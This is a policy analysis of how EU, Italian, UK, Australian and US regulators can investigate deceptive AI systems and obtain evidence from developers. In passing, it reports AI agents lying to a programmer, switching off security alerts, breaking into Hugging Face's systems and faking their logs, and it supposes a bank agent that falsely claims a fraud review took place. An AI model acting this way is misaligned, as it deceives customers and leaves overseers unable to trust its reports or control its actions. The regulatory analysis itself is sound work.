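In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) argues that the Act can still apply. The Act counts supplying a system "for own use in the Union" as putting it into service. It also covers organizations in the EU that use AI systems, as well as systems elsewhere whose output people use in the EU. On this reading, the Act would cover OpenAI if its staff in Dublin worked with the agent or used the code it wrote. Pistillo accepts that the question is open and that the Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Moving a program from one version to another looks more like ordinary engineering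 than scientific research.

This argument is of limited use to an investigator. The provisions Pistillo relies on here concern AI systems, and a coding agent is not normally a high-risk system. An investigator who won the argument could invoke Articles 5 and 50, but these are unlikely to cover the Astra agent's lie. Article 55 applies to models, which the Act covers only once a provider places them on the EU market.

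The Act's preamble offers a basis for applying the Act to some models that a company never releases. It excludes a provider's own model if the provider uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. This suggests that the rules could apply to an unreleased model that writes essential code for ChatGPT. But a preamble can only help to interpret the Act's articles, and OpenAI would argue that none of them imposes duties for such a model.

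The Astra incident may not require any of this. If OpenAI already offered GPT-6 Astra in the EU, the model was on the market and Article 55 applied to it, wherever the programmer was. The Code of Practice requires signatories to tell the AI Office how they use a model, and Pistillo points out that this includes using it to develop and oversee other models. The AI Office could compare OpenAI's description with what its agents were doing in October.

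The Act probably covers deception inside a company by a model that the company has released, and arguably covers a test of that model's close relative. Its coverage is weakest for a new model that the company never releases, even though such a model may be more capable than anything on sale. Lawmakers could fix this by stating that Article 55 applies to internal use, as SB 53 does for its own risk assessments.

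### What the delays leave out

The Digital Omnibus postponed most of the duties for high-risk AI systems. The duties for systems used in sensitive areas, such as hiring and credit, now start on December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026. Systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices, have until August 2, 2028.

The delay does not affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, so its inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic can continue. Article 5 and the duty to disclose AI also apply now. Providers that released a general-purpose model before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to make it comply with the rules for such models, so an investigator looking into an old chatbot should first check when its model was released.

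National authorities lose much more from the postponement. The delayed rules would require high-risk systems to record events automatically and the organizations that use them to keep those logs for at least six months. Without such logs, an authority may be unable to establish what a hiring tool showed a recruiter in March if nobody complains until June. The authorities' access to source code is also of little use for now, because it is meant for checking requirements that don't yet apply.

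Supporters of the delay had a reasonable argument, because the technical standards companies need for compliance were late. Several member states had also missed the August 2025 deadline for designating their authorities, so some countries might not have enforced the duties had they applied earlier. But until December 2027, the delay means that job applicants and borrowers misled by an AI system will usually have to rely on data protection or consumer law instead of the AI Act.

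## Consumer and data protection authorities outside the United States

Consumer and data protection laws can cover much of the deception that the AI Act does not, because they apply whether or not a company uses AI. Italy, the United Kingdom and Australia all prohibit misleading commercial conduct without requiring proof of intent. Each also has a separate data protection authority, which can act even when nobody has bought anything.

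| Authority | What it must show | What it can demand | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy: AGCM (competition and consumers) | A practice likely to mislead the average consumer into a different decision | Information, documents, inspections | €10 million |
| Italy: Garante (personal data) | A breach of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Any information it needs, access to data and premises | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
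| UK: Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Much the same test as in Italy | Information, documents, entry to business premises | £300,000 or 10% of worldwide turnover |
| UK: Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | A breach of the UK's version of the GDPR | Information, inspections, a chance to watch the system run | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| Australia: Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) | Conduct in trade or commerce that is likely to mislead | Information, documents, sworn testimony | At least A$50 million for false claims about goods or services |

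Where the table gives two figures, the higher one applies.

### Italy

In June 2025 the AGCM opened a case against the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek, which it suspected of failing to tell users clearly that the chatbot can "hallucinate", or produce false information. ECC-Net Italia's *Antitrust launches investigation into DeepSeek over lack of disclosure on “Hallucinations”* lists the legal basis as Articles 20, 21 and 22 of the Consumer Code, which cover unfair practices, misleading actions and misleading omissions. Before the case, DeepSeek showed users only a generic notice that they were dealing with an AI system, according to GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*.

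The AGCM closed the case in December 2025 after DeepSeek offered binding commitments. The closure became public the following month in Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek* (2026). The authority reached similar deals with the French developer Mistral and with Scaleup, a Turkish company whose Nova AI app gives users access to several chatbots. The AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026) describes the terms. The companies added a permanent warning in Italian below the chat window and further warnings before users register or pay. DeepSeek also promised to invest in reducing hallucinations, while the authority accepted that current technology cannot eliminate them.

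The AGCM made no finding of infringement, and PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026) confirms that it imposed no fines. The companies had 120 days to comply before risking a fine, according to The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI*. A company that breaks its commitments can be fined up to €10 million.

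The AGCM needed little evidence for this case. Chatbots are widely known to make things up, so it only had to check whether the screen warned users of this, which didn't require logs or a copy of the model. But the result offers little guidance on more serious deception. A customer can't learn from a line of small print that a coding agent has skipped the tests it claims to have run. The settlement also leaves open whether a shop could use such a warning to escape its chatbot's invented refund policy. It should not be able to, because a general caution does not correct a specific false promise.

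The AGCM can require a company to prove that its factual claims are accurate, which would suit a claim like OpenAI's "universal monitoring". Its power to compel companies to hand over information is weak, because the fine for withholding it is at most tens of thousands of euros, a negligible amount for a large developer.

The Garante has been faster and more aggressive. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), it opened its ChatGPT case on its own initiative after press reports of a technical fault on March 20, 2023. On March 30, it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban in April on condition that OpenAI make changes, and sent the company two rounds of questions that year. In November 2024, it fined OpenAI €15 million for violations that included failing to report the data breach, failing to show a legal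 basis for training on personal data, and giving users too little information. It also ordered a six-month public information campaign.

In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the decision. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a main office in the EU deals mainly with that country's data protection authority. Ireland's authority had recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU base on February 15, 2024, about three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended by then, and it had already sent Ireland its files on those that were continuing. The court rejected that distinction and held that the whole case should have gone to the Irish authority, because the Garante had not made a final decision when the subsidiary was recognized (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

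PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that the scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga pointed out that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. On this reading, a company can remove a nearly finished case from an authority by opening an office elsewhere, though companies do have a fair interest in not facing 27 regulators over one product. An investigator should check where a developer has its main EU office before starting a case and again before signing the decision.

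A company with no office in the EU gets no such protection. In 2025 the Garante fined Luka, the US maker of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. At the start of 2025 the Garante also restricted DeepSeek's processing of Italian users' data, after the app gained millions of downloads within days (Garante Privacy (2026)). DeepSeek had told the Garante that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it.

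### The United Kingdom

Until April 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had to persuade a court that a company had broken consumer law. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the CMA can now decide this itself, fine the company and order it to compensate customers. The company can appeal to the courts.

A commercial practice is misleading if it contains false information or gives a misleading overall impression, and is likely to change the average consumer's decision. That includes decisions after the sale, such as whether to ask for a refund. A shop's chatbot wrongly telling a customer that the refund period has ended would be a straightforward case.

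The CMA gathers evidence mainly through information notices. A company that ignores one or answers falsely risks a fine of up to 1% of its worldwide turnover, plus daily penalties. Companies therefore have much more reason to comply with the CMA's demands than with the AGCM's. The CMA doesn't appear to have used its new powers in an AI deception case yet. Its first investigations under them, in November 2025, concerned hidden fees and pressure selling.

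The ICO has the better tools for examining a system. It can send an information notice with written questions, and knowingly or recklessly giving a false answer can be a crime. An assessment notice can require a company to let officials into its premises, show them documents and equipment, explain what they are looking at and let them observe the processing of personal data. ICO staff could therefore watch an agent handle customer records and ask an engineer what each log entry means. A 2025 law added powers to compel interviews and to make a company commission a report from an approved expert. These reports could help an authority that has too few engineers of its own.

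The ICO's best-known chatbot case ended without a fine. In October 2023, the ICO issued a preliminary notice against Snap, saying the company might have failed to properly assess the privacy risks its My AI chatbot posed to users. Snap carried out a fuller assessment, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024.

### Australia

Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law bans misleading or deceptive conduct "in trade or commerce". The victim need not be a consumer, so a business that bought a coding agent could rely on section 18. Breaching it carries no fine, so to get one the ACCC normally has to go to court and prove a false claim about goods or services under a separate provision.

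The words "in trade or commerce" probably exclude the GPT-6 Astra agent's lie to a programmer inside OpenAI. In 1990 Australia's High Court considered the case of a building worker who fell after his foreman wrongly told him how some grates were fixed in place. The court held that the foreman's statement was an internal matter and not conduct in trade or commerce. An agent's false report to its own developer seems to be a similar internal matter.

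Section 155 of the Competition and Consumer Act lets the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) demand information and documents and question people under oath. Refusing to comply is a crime. When a developer advertises its safety testing, the ACCC can take a quick first step by sending a substantiation notice, which gives the company 21 days to produce evidence for its claims.

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) has shown that it can prove deception by software. Trivago, a hotel comparison site, told Australians that it would help them find the cheapest rates, but its algorithm gave great weight to how much booking sites paid Trivago. The ACCC relied on expert evidence about the algorithm, and in 2022 a court ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million. The same method of comparing a company's promise with what its system does would apply to a large language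 model, although experts can study a ranking formula more easily.

The Medicare breach fits poorly under consumer or privacy law, because the agent made no claim to a customer and reached aggregated statistics rather than patients' records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said in September that a taskforce would examine whether the breach had broken Australian law (Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026)). By November 10 it was still unclear whether it had, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). OpenAI will not face criminal penalties, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Australia's computer crime laws generally require intent, so they raise the same difficulty as the main US hacking statute.

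The Australian government commissioned a rapid review of whether its laws, reporting rules and penalties were adequate. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* sets out the review's scope. The government has withheld the full report but accepted all 18 recommendations. One is to consider a "failure to prevent" offense, which would apply when a company's model engages in harmful conduct and the company did not take reasonable steps to stop it. A prosecutor would then have to examine the company's actions rather than the intent of the model or an employee. Australia already has a similar offense for foreign bribery.

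The Australian government also plans an AI safety regulator, with legislation due in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could penalize companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. Companies may also have to report "misaligned behaviour", meaning conduct that conflicts with a developer's intentions. Under that definition, OpenAI would probably have had to report both October monitoring incidents.

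Another recommendation is to protect companies that disclose incidents and near misses, similar to Australia's existing "limited use" rules, which restrict how agencies can use information that a company volunteers about a cyber incident. These rules encourage candor, but a regulator that wants to punish the company may have to compel disclosure of the same facts. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to carry out the investigations in the plan.

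### When data protection law is the better tool

Unlike a consumer authority, which has to connect a false statement to somebody's decision, a data protection authority only has to show that a company mishandled personal data. It can ask questions before it knows whether this happened. The GDPR requires companies to keep records of what personal data they process and why, and to assess risky uses in advance. The authority can demand these records and assessments, along with any chat or agent logs that contain personal data.

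This makes data protection law particularly useful for investigating deception inside a company, where no consumer agency can establish grounds to investigate so easily. The GPT-6.1 Sol agent that switched off security alerts had been told not to send messages while it searched OpenAI's Slack history, which would contain employees' names and conversations. If any of those employees worked in Europe, an authority there could ask what the agent read, who supervised it and what happened when the alerts stopped.

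Data protection authorities can also act before anyone has proved harm. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check within weeks of Italy's 2023 ban. In August 2024 Ireland's authority asked the High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. In both cases the authority changed the company's behavior without a lasting fine.

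The GDPR also directly covers false output about people, because it requires personal data to be accurate. A security researcher complained to Poland's data protection authority that ChatGPT had invented details of his life, and the advocacy group noyb filed a complaint in Austria about the same problem. People can make such complaints even if they bought nothing and didn't believe the chatbot. Progress has been poor, though, and by March 2026 Italy's was the only European authority that had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period.

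Data protection law is a bad choice if the evidence contains no personal data, as with the Medicare statistics. Its remedy can also fail to stop the deception, since a company might fix its legal basis for using customers' records while its agent keeps lying about what it did with them. An investigator who wants to stop the lying should use the data authority to get the records and a consumer authority to challenge the lie, provided the law lets the two authorities share evidence.

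### Getting evidence from a company abroad

If the ACCC wanted OpenAI's logs of the Medicare breach, it would first need to suspect a violation of a law it enforces. The breach itself is unlikely to qualify, so the ACCC would do better to investigate what OpenAI told Australian customers about its safeguards and ask for the logs as evidence on that point.

Australian consumer law applies to conduct abroad by companies that carry on business in Australia. In 2017 an appeals court applied it to Valve, a US video game company that sold games to Australians online but had no office there. OpenAI also sells subscriptions to Australians online. In Britain, the Court of Appeal held in 2024 that the Competition and Markets Authority could require BMW and Volkswagen in Germany to produce documents in a competition case.

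The simplest way to serve a demand is to deliver it to a local subsidiary. But a sales office in Sydney may not control logs held in California, so the demand should name the parent company too.

Enforcement is harder because US courts generally refuse to collect another country's fines. An authority therefore depends on the company having local assets or wanting to keep doing business in its country. Neither applies to Clearview AI, a US facial recognition company with no European office. Several European authorities have fined it tens of millions of euros in total, and it has not paid. In October 2025 a British tribunal confirmed that the ICO, the UK's data protection authority, had jurisdiction over Clearview, but the ruling doesn't let the ICO seize the company's money in New York.

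Australia's planned standards would apply to every frontier developer that wants to operate there, which is probably a stronger threat than any fine. The threat is weaker for a company that does little business in the country than for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have far more to lose.

A foreign authority can also get help from inside the United States:

- **A federal court.** A US statute, section 1782, lets judges order a person or company in their district to provide evidence for a foreign proceeding. In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the Supreme Court held that this could include a European Commission investigation. The judge has discretion to refuse.
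- **The FTC.** Under the US SAFE WEB Act, the FTC can share confidential evidence with a foreign agency and even use its own compulsory powers on that agency's behalf. The foreign agency must promise confidentiality and must be investigating conduct similar to what the FTC itself prohibits. These powers expire in September 2027 unless Congress renews them.
- **The Justice Department.** Police can ask for evidence through a mutual legal assistance treaty, but this is slow and requires a criminal investigation. A newer agreement lets Australian police send some orders directly to US technology companies, but they can't use it to target a US company itself.

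The FTC is the most promising of these for deception, because it has already demanded safety incident records from OpenAI. The ACCC could ask for the parts of those records that concern claims made to Australians. An Australian cyber security agency investigating the break-in might not qualify, because hacking by an agent is not clearly the kind of commercial deception the statute covers. The UK's 2024 Act also lets the CMA gather evidence for foreign authorities, subject to conditions including government approval.

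None of this helps if authorities and developers don't know whom to contact. OpenAI sent its notice of the Medicare breach to an inbox for tips from the public, where it sat unread for almost 36 hours. The news didn't reach Australia's cyber security coordinator, its AI Safety Institute and the prime minister's office until nine days after the email, according to Information Age. Having a named contact at each major developer would cost almost nothing. It would also let an authority immediately ask the developer to keep the logs, long before any treaty request could arrive.

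### When the developer has published the model

Some developers, including DeepSeek, publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run the models. Italy's order against DeepSeek restricts what the company does with Italians' data, but it doesn't stop an Italian business from running a downloaded copy on its own computers, which would send DeepSeek no data. The warnings that DeepSeek promised the AGCM don't appear in other companies' apps either.

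If a foreign developer publishes weights and runs no service, most of an authority's usual powers are of little use. The developer has no chat logs, no customers in the country and perhaps no assets there. It also can't recall the model. An authority could ask a hosting site such as Hugging Face to remove the weights, but existing copies would keep working.

The authority can still investigate whoever put the model to use. The Nova AI case is a useful precedent because the AGCM obtained commitments from a company that sold access to chatbots, not only from companies that built them. A shop that runs a downloaded model is as responsible for what it tells customers as a shop that rents one from OpenAI. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, advised in 2024 that businesses should check whether a model's developer trained it lawfully before they deploy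 it, and an authority can ask for evidence of that check.

Published weights also let an investigator run the exact model as many times as necessary without the developer's permission, and let other experts repeat the tests. The investigator still can't get the developer's training records, test results or any warnings from its staff, which could show what the developer knew. A local business may be able to show that it had no idea the model misreported its work. It would still be liable for misleading customers under most consumer laws, but the company that did know might be in a country whose authorities won't help the investigator.

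The problem is worst when an agent built on published weights breaks into a third party's systems. No developer has logs of the attack, and it's possible that nobody will come forward as OpenAI did. The authority then has to find out who was running the agent, starting from the victim's records and those of the companies that supplied the agent's computing power and internet connection.

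## When a sector regulator can act

Bank examiners, vehicle safety officials and medical device inspectors can look inside a company before anyone has complained. Companies in these industries accept inspection as a condition of doing business, so their regulators often have more access than a consumer agency that starts with a subpoena. But that access extends only to the firms or products they oversee. If a bank runs its chatbot on another company's model, the bank's regulator may have no power over the company that built the model.

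### Finance

Federal regulators examine most US banks on site every 12 to 18 months. Examiners don't need to suspect wrongdoing to read customer complaints, chat logs, supplier contracts and the instructions a bank gave its chatbot. The regulators also enforce the FTC Act's ban on deceptive practices by banks, which the FTC itself cannot do.

Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, regulators can examine certain services that another company performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, reminded suppliers of this power in its *Request for Information Regarding Community Banks' Engagement With Core Service Providers* (2025) and counted AI among the essential services that banks buy. Covington's *OCC RFI on Community Bank Engagement with Core and Essential Service Providers* (2025) notes that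 regulators already examine significant suppliers. Banks must also notify their regulator of contracts for these services within 30 days, so the regulator should know which suppliers to question.

Examiners have less guidance on how to judge what they find. In April 2026 the federal bank regulators replaced their guidance on managing model risk. The new version excludes generative and agentic AI as too novel, and examiners will not criticize a bank for departing from it, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). An examiner can still object to a chatbot that misleads customers, but has no agreed standard for how the bank should have tested it.

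Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act, British regulators can require a bank to commission and pay for a report from an expert they approve, called a skilled person. This is a good option for a regulator that is short of engineers. Companies that supply the bank with services related to the matter must assist the expert, and a court can order them to. That duty should cover a developer that sells its model directly to the bank. It is doubtful that the duty covers one that sells to the bank's software vendor, and a British order may be hard to enforce against a developer in San Francisco.

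Under newer UK rules, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. Regulators can then set rules for the supplier, demand information from it and investigate it (HM Treasury, 2024). They can also order skilled-person reviews of it, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*.

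In January 2026, a parliamentary committee called for the UK Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*). The first four designations, in July, covered Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle companies. Five more followed in November, including BlackRock and Bloomberg (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list.

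The gap matters because British finance depends heavily on third-party AI. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) cites a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct.

US securities law is an exception to the usual pattern because it can apply directly to an AI developer. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what companies in any industry tell investors. In March 2024 it settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid $400,000 in total over false claims about their use of AI (Ravi, Southwell and Babendreier, in *AI and the Law*). Delphia had falsely said that it used clients' spending and social media data to guide its investments.

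*US enforcement agencies intensify scrutiny of AI washing* (Cohen, Beguiristain and colleagues, 2025) reports that SEC examiners were already asking investment advisers for their AI marketing documents, models and supplier details before the SEC announced those cases. It also reports that prosecutors brought criminal charges in April 2025 against Alberto Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, for defrauding investors. Saniger allegedly told them that AI completed customers' purchases, when contractors in the Philippines were doing it by hand.

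These cases concern people's statements about AI rather than an AI's own statements, so the same approach would not help a bank customer misled by a chatbot. It would suit a claim like OpenAI's "universal monitoring" if the company repeated it to investors. Materiality would be easier to prove than in a consumer case, because investors obviously care about safety failures that could lead a dozen states to sue. The rules against fraud also apply to private companies raising money. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, so an SEC investigator could compare its filing with its incident records.

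### Vehicles

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety agency, avoids part of the developer problem by treating driving software as vehicle equipment, so the software's developer has to report crashes just as a carmaker does. Its first such reporting order, in 2021, went to 108 companies, including AI and software firms (Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021)).

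The current version is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). Companies have five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist. They must report many lesser crashes of self-driving vehicles monthly. An allegation in a news story triggers the duty, even if the company has not verified it. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

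The order also covers prototypes on public roads, so a carmaker cannot avoid it by calling a drive a test. OpenAI, by contrast, can argue that the EU AI Act did not apply to the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

The most useful case for an AI investigator involved Cruise, General Motors' self-driving taxi company. On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped. Its software did not detect that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

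Cruise employees met NHTSA officials by video the next morning. They described the crash without mentioning the dragging and tried to play a recording, but technical problems kept the part with the dragging from playing. That afternoon Cruise filed a written report that also left out the dragging. It gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but omitted the dragging again in its ten-day report. NHTSA's *Consent Order* states that Cruise did not describe the dragging in a report until November 3.

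Cruise paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty in 2024. It also agreed to report every 90 days on its software updates, traffic violations and safety benchmarks. In a separate criminal case, Cruise admitted to filing a false report to influence the federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). California's utilities commission also fined the company $112,500 over an alleged cover-up (Transport Topics, *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*).

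About $2.1 million was a small amount for a company of that size, and losing its permit hurt it more. California's Department of Motor Vehicles took away Cruise's right to carry passengers without a driver, and the company suspended driverless service nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars, according to Chapman (2024), in *NHTSA*. NHTSA later closed its investigation of the cars themselves, partly because Cruise had gone out of business.

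Cruise, not its car, misled the regulator, and NHTSA could prove the omission because it had the video. An investigator should always demand the raw record alongside the company's account. With an AI agent, that record is usually a log, which can be weaker evidence than a video. METR found, for example, that the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion had faked parts of their logs.

NHTSA can also check a company's claims when there has been no crash. On September 3, 2026, the day Tesla put its Cybercab into commercial service in Austin, the agency opened an audit of the data behind Tesla's claim that the car met federal standards (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The Cybercab has no steering wheel or brake pedal, and NHTSA wanted to know which standards Tesla had decided did not apply to it.

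In November, NHTSA began checking whether Waymo's robotaxis had stopped passing parked school buses. Waymo had said that a software fix was fully in place by November 17, 2025, but most of the reported incidents came after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. No AI law discussed so far gives a regulator such an established procedure for checking whether a developer's fix worked.

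Members of the public can also start the process. In September 2026, somebody petitioned NHTSA with three video links that allegedly showed Tesla robotaxis speeding in school zones. The agency opened an evaluation about two weeks later (NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026)).

NHTSA's authority is limited to road safety, so it has no reason to get involved if a car's voice assistant invents a warranty term. Its crash data also depends on companies reporting honestly. When NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting order in 2025, Consumer Reports objected in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that the new version dropped some reports and did little about underreporting.

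### Health

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can inspect a medical device maker's premises and records without suspecting a violation. Software counts as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. In February 2026, inspectors also gained access to a manufacturer's internal audits and its audits of suppliers, which earlier rules protected from inspection.

Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries linked to a device, normally within 30 days. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. This covers near misses, which the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident excludes. If a scan-reading program indicated to a radiologist that it had checked every image when it had skipped some, the manufacturer would probably have to report the malfunction even if the radiologist caught the error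 in time.

The FDA's access is limited because it depends on what the maker says its product is for. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of May 2026, the agency had not approved any AI chatbot to diagnose or treat a mental disorder. Many people use general-purpose chatbots for this anyway, but a developer that markets its product as an all-round assistant can argue that it does not make medical devices. The FDA's quality rules also exempt companies that make only components, so a developer whose model is part of another company's device may never face an inspection.

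In the best-known case about false claims for hospital AI, a state attorney general, not a health regulator, took action. Pieces Technologies sold software that summarized patients' records for hospital staff. Texas accused it of exaggerating the software's accuracy, including by advertising fewer than one severe hallucination per 100,000 summaries. The company settled in 2024. Ravi and colleagues note that Texas pursued the developer and not the four hospitals that used its product. Texas used consumer law to reach the developer, which would have been difficult under hospital regulation.

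A chatbot that claims to be a licensed clinician is easier to act against. In August 2025, Texas's attorney general demanded information from Meta and Character.AI about chatbots that allegedly posed as mental health professionals. The bodies that license doctors and therapists may also be able to act. Since January 2026, California law has banned AI products from implying that their health advice comes from a licensed person. Licensing boards can enforce the ban against companies that develop or deploy such products.

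The evidence is unusually easy to collect. An investigator can ask the chatbot for its license number, save the answer and check it against the public register, without needing logs or model weights. But the law does not cover a chatbot that says it is an AI and then gives false medical advice.

### Government use

When a federal agency uses AI, its inspector general can investigate, with access to nearly any record the agency holds and the power to subpoena documents from contractors. Suppose a benefits agency's chatbot tells people that an official has reviewed their claim when nobody has. The inspector general could get the chat logs from the agency and subpoena the supplier's test results. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, can also examine the agency's records and, under many contracts, the contractor's.

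Inspectors general can also investigate companies that lie to their agencies. The Transportation Department's inspector general and the FBI jointly investigated Cruise's false report.

An audit office can investigate before an incident occurs. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms the Dutch government used and found that six failed to meet basic requirements. A similar review might have caught the error in New York City's chatbot for business owners, which wrongly told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips. Journalists exposed that error in 2024.

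In Australia, the Auditor-General can demand information from anyone for an audit. An audit of how Services Australia handled the Medicare breach could in principle include questions to OpenAI, or at least to its Australian office.

Government watchdogs such as inspectors general can mostly recommend changes but not order them. Most federal inspectors general also cannot force a contractor's engineers to testify, and their independence is less secure because President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. An agency can make up for some of this when it buys an AI system by requiring the supplier to keep logs and give investigators access to them. This requirement is easier to get before the agency signs the contract, because a supplier has few reasons to agree to it after something has gone wrong.

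### A bank agent that invents a reason

Suppose a bank's AI customer-service agent refuses to refund a debit card payment that the customer says a thief made. The agent says the fraud team reviewed the payment and found it genuine, but nobody reviewed it. The bank bought the agent from a software vendor, which built it on an AI developer's model and runs that model through a cloud company.

| Who the investigator wants to question | United States | United Kingdom |
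|---|---|---|
| The bank | Its federal regulator can examine it at any time | The FCA can demand records or require a skilled-person report |
| The software vendor | The regulator can examine the service it performs for the bank | It must assist the skilled person |
| The cloud company | Examinable if it performs a covered service | Designated companies are subject to oversight of their resilience |
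| The model's developer | Disputed, because it may not perform a service for the bank | No clear power unless it supplies the bank directly |

Investigating the bank is the easy part, because examiners can check every refusal the agent issued over six months for a matching review in the fraud team's files. Missing reviews would prove that the agent made false statements and show which customers the bank should repay, without anyone having to understand the model. An American customer may be able to expose the lie on their own. The bank must investigate the customer's claim, explain its findings in writing and, if asked, hand over the documents it relied on, which in this case would not exist.

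Finding the cause takes more work. The bank may have told the agent to keep refunds down. The vendor may have failed to connect the agent to the fraud team's system. Or the model may tend to report work it has not done. Records from the bank and the vendor should reveal the first two. To check the third, examiners could have the bank rerun the saved conversations with neutral instructions and count how often the agent still falsely reports a review.

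If it often does, the model is the likely cause. But only the developer's files would show whether its own tests had revealed the problem, and whether it sold the model without warning anyone. The regulator may not have the power to demand those files. A US regulator could argue that the Bank Service Company Act covers subcontractors, since it applies to services that a bank obtains "by contract or otherwise". The developer would answer that it supplies a general tool and that the vendor serves the bank. Congress wrote the 1962 law for companies that sorted checks and prepared statements, so the developer may well have the better argument.

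In Britain, designating the developer as a critical third party would not let financial regulators investigate whether its model deceives customers. According to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), this oversight covers only the resilience of the services a company provides. A model that misleads customers would still count as resilient if it ran without interruption.

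The bank could close the gap by contract, requiring the vendor to pass on any warnings from the developer and to obtain audit rights over the model. A large bank might get such terms, but the OCC has heard from many small banks that they have little bargaining power even with their main technology suppliers. Banks have a strong interest in more direct supervision of suppliers because they answer to the customer no matter who caused the error. In the Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), banking trade groups list the 1962 act as a tool for holding vendors accountable.

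Otherwise the regulator needs help from a body that can question the developer, such as the FTC, a state attorney general or, if the model is on the EU market, the AI Office. But US bank regulators normally keep examination findings secret, so another agency may have to ask for them, and other banks that use the same model may never hear of the problem. Covington reports that the OCC has asked whether it should share parts of its reports on suppliers with more banks. It should do so, at least when an examiner finds that a supplier's product gives customers false information.

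### Sector regulators or a central AI regulator

People who want sector regulators to lead can cite the parts of the bank example that worked. An examiner knows when a bank must give a refund, where it keeps its fraud files and how to get customers repaid. A new AI agency would have to learn this for banking, then again for hospitals and cars. The *Mills Review*, a July 2026 report that the FCA commissioned on AI in retail finance, partly supports this view. According to CMS's summary, also titled *The Mills Review*, the report found the existing rules broadly sound but likely to come under strain as AI systems act more independently.

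Existing rules can also give an investigator a person to question. Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, named executives are accountable for particular parts of a financial firm. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expects that regime to stay as it is, although the FCA will review which activities it regulates. Nobody at a model's developer has an equivalent duty to the FCA.

The case for a central regulator rests on that gap. One model can misreport its work in a bank, a hospital and a benefits office in the same week, and three regulators might each treat it as a local fault. None of them oversees the developer, and each would have to hire from the same small pool of engineers. The *Mills Review* noted that responsibility is becoming harder to divide between firms, their suppliers and model developers, according to Freeths' *FCA's Mills Review*.

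A central AI agency can be short of staff, as the AI Office was when it began enforcing the AI Act, and it gives companies a single target for lobbying. A company could also use the agency's existence as an excuse, telling a bank examiner that a false refund decision is a matter for the agency.

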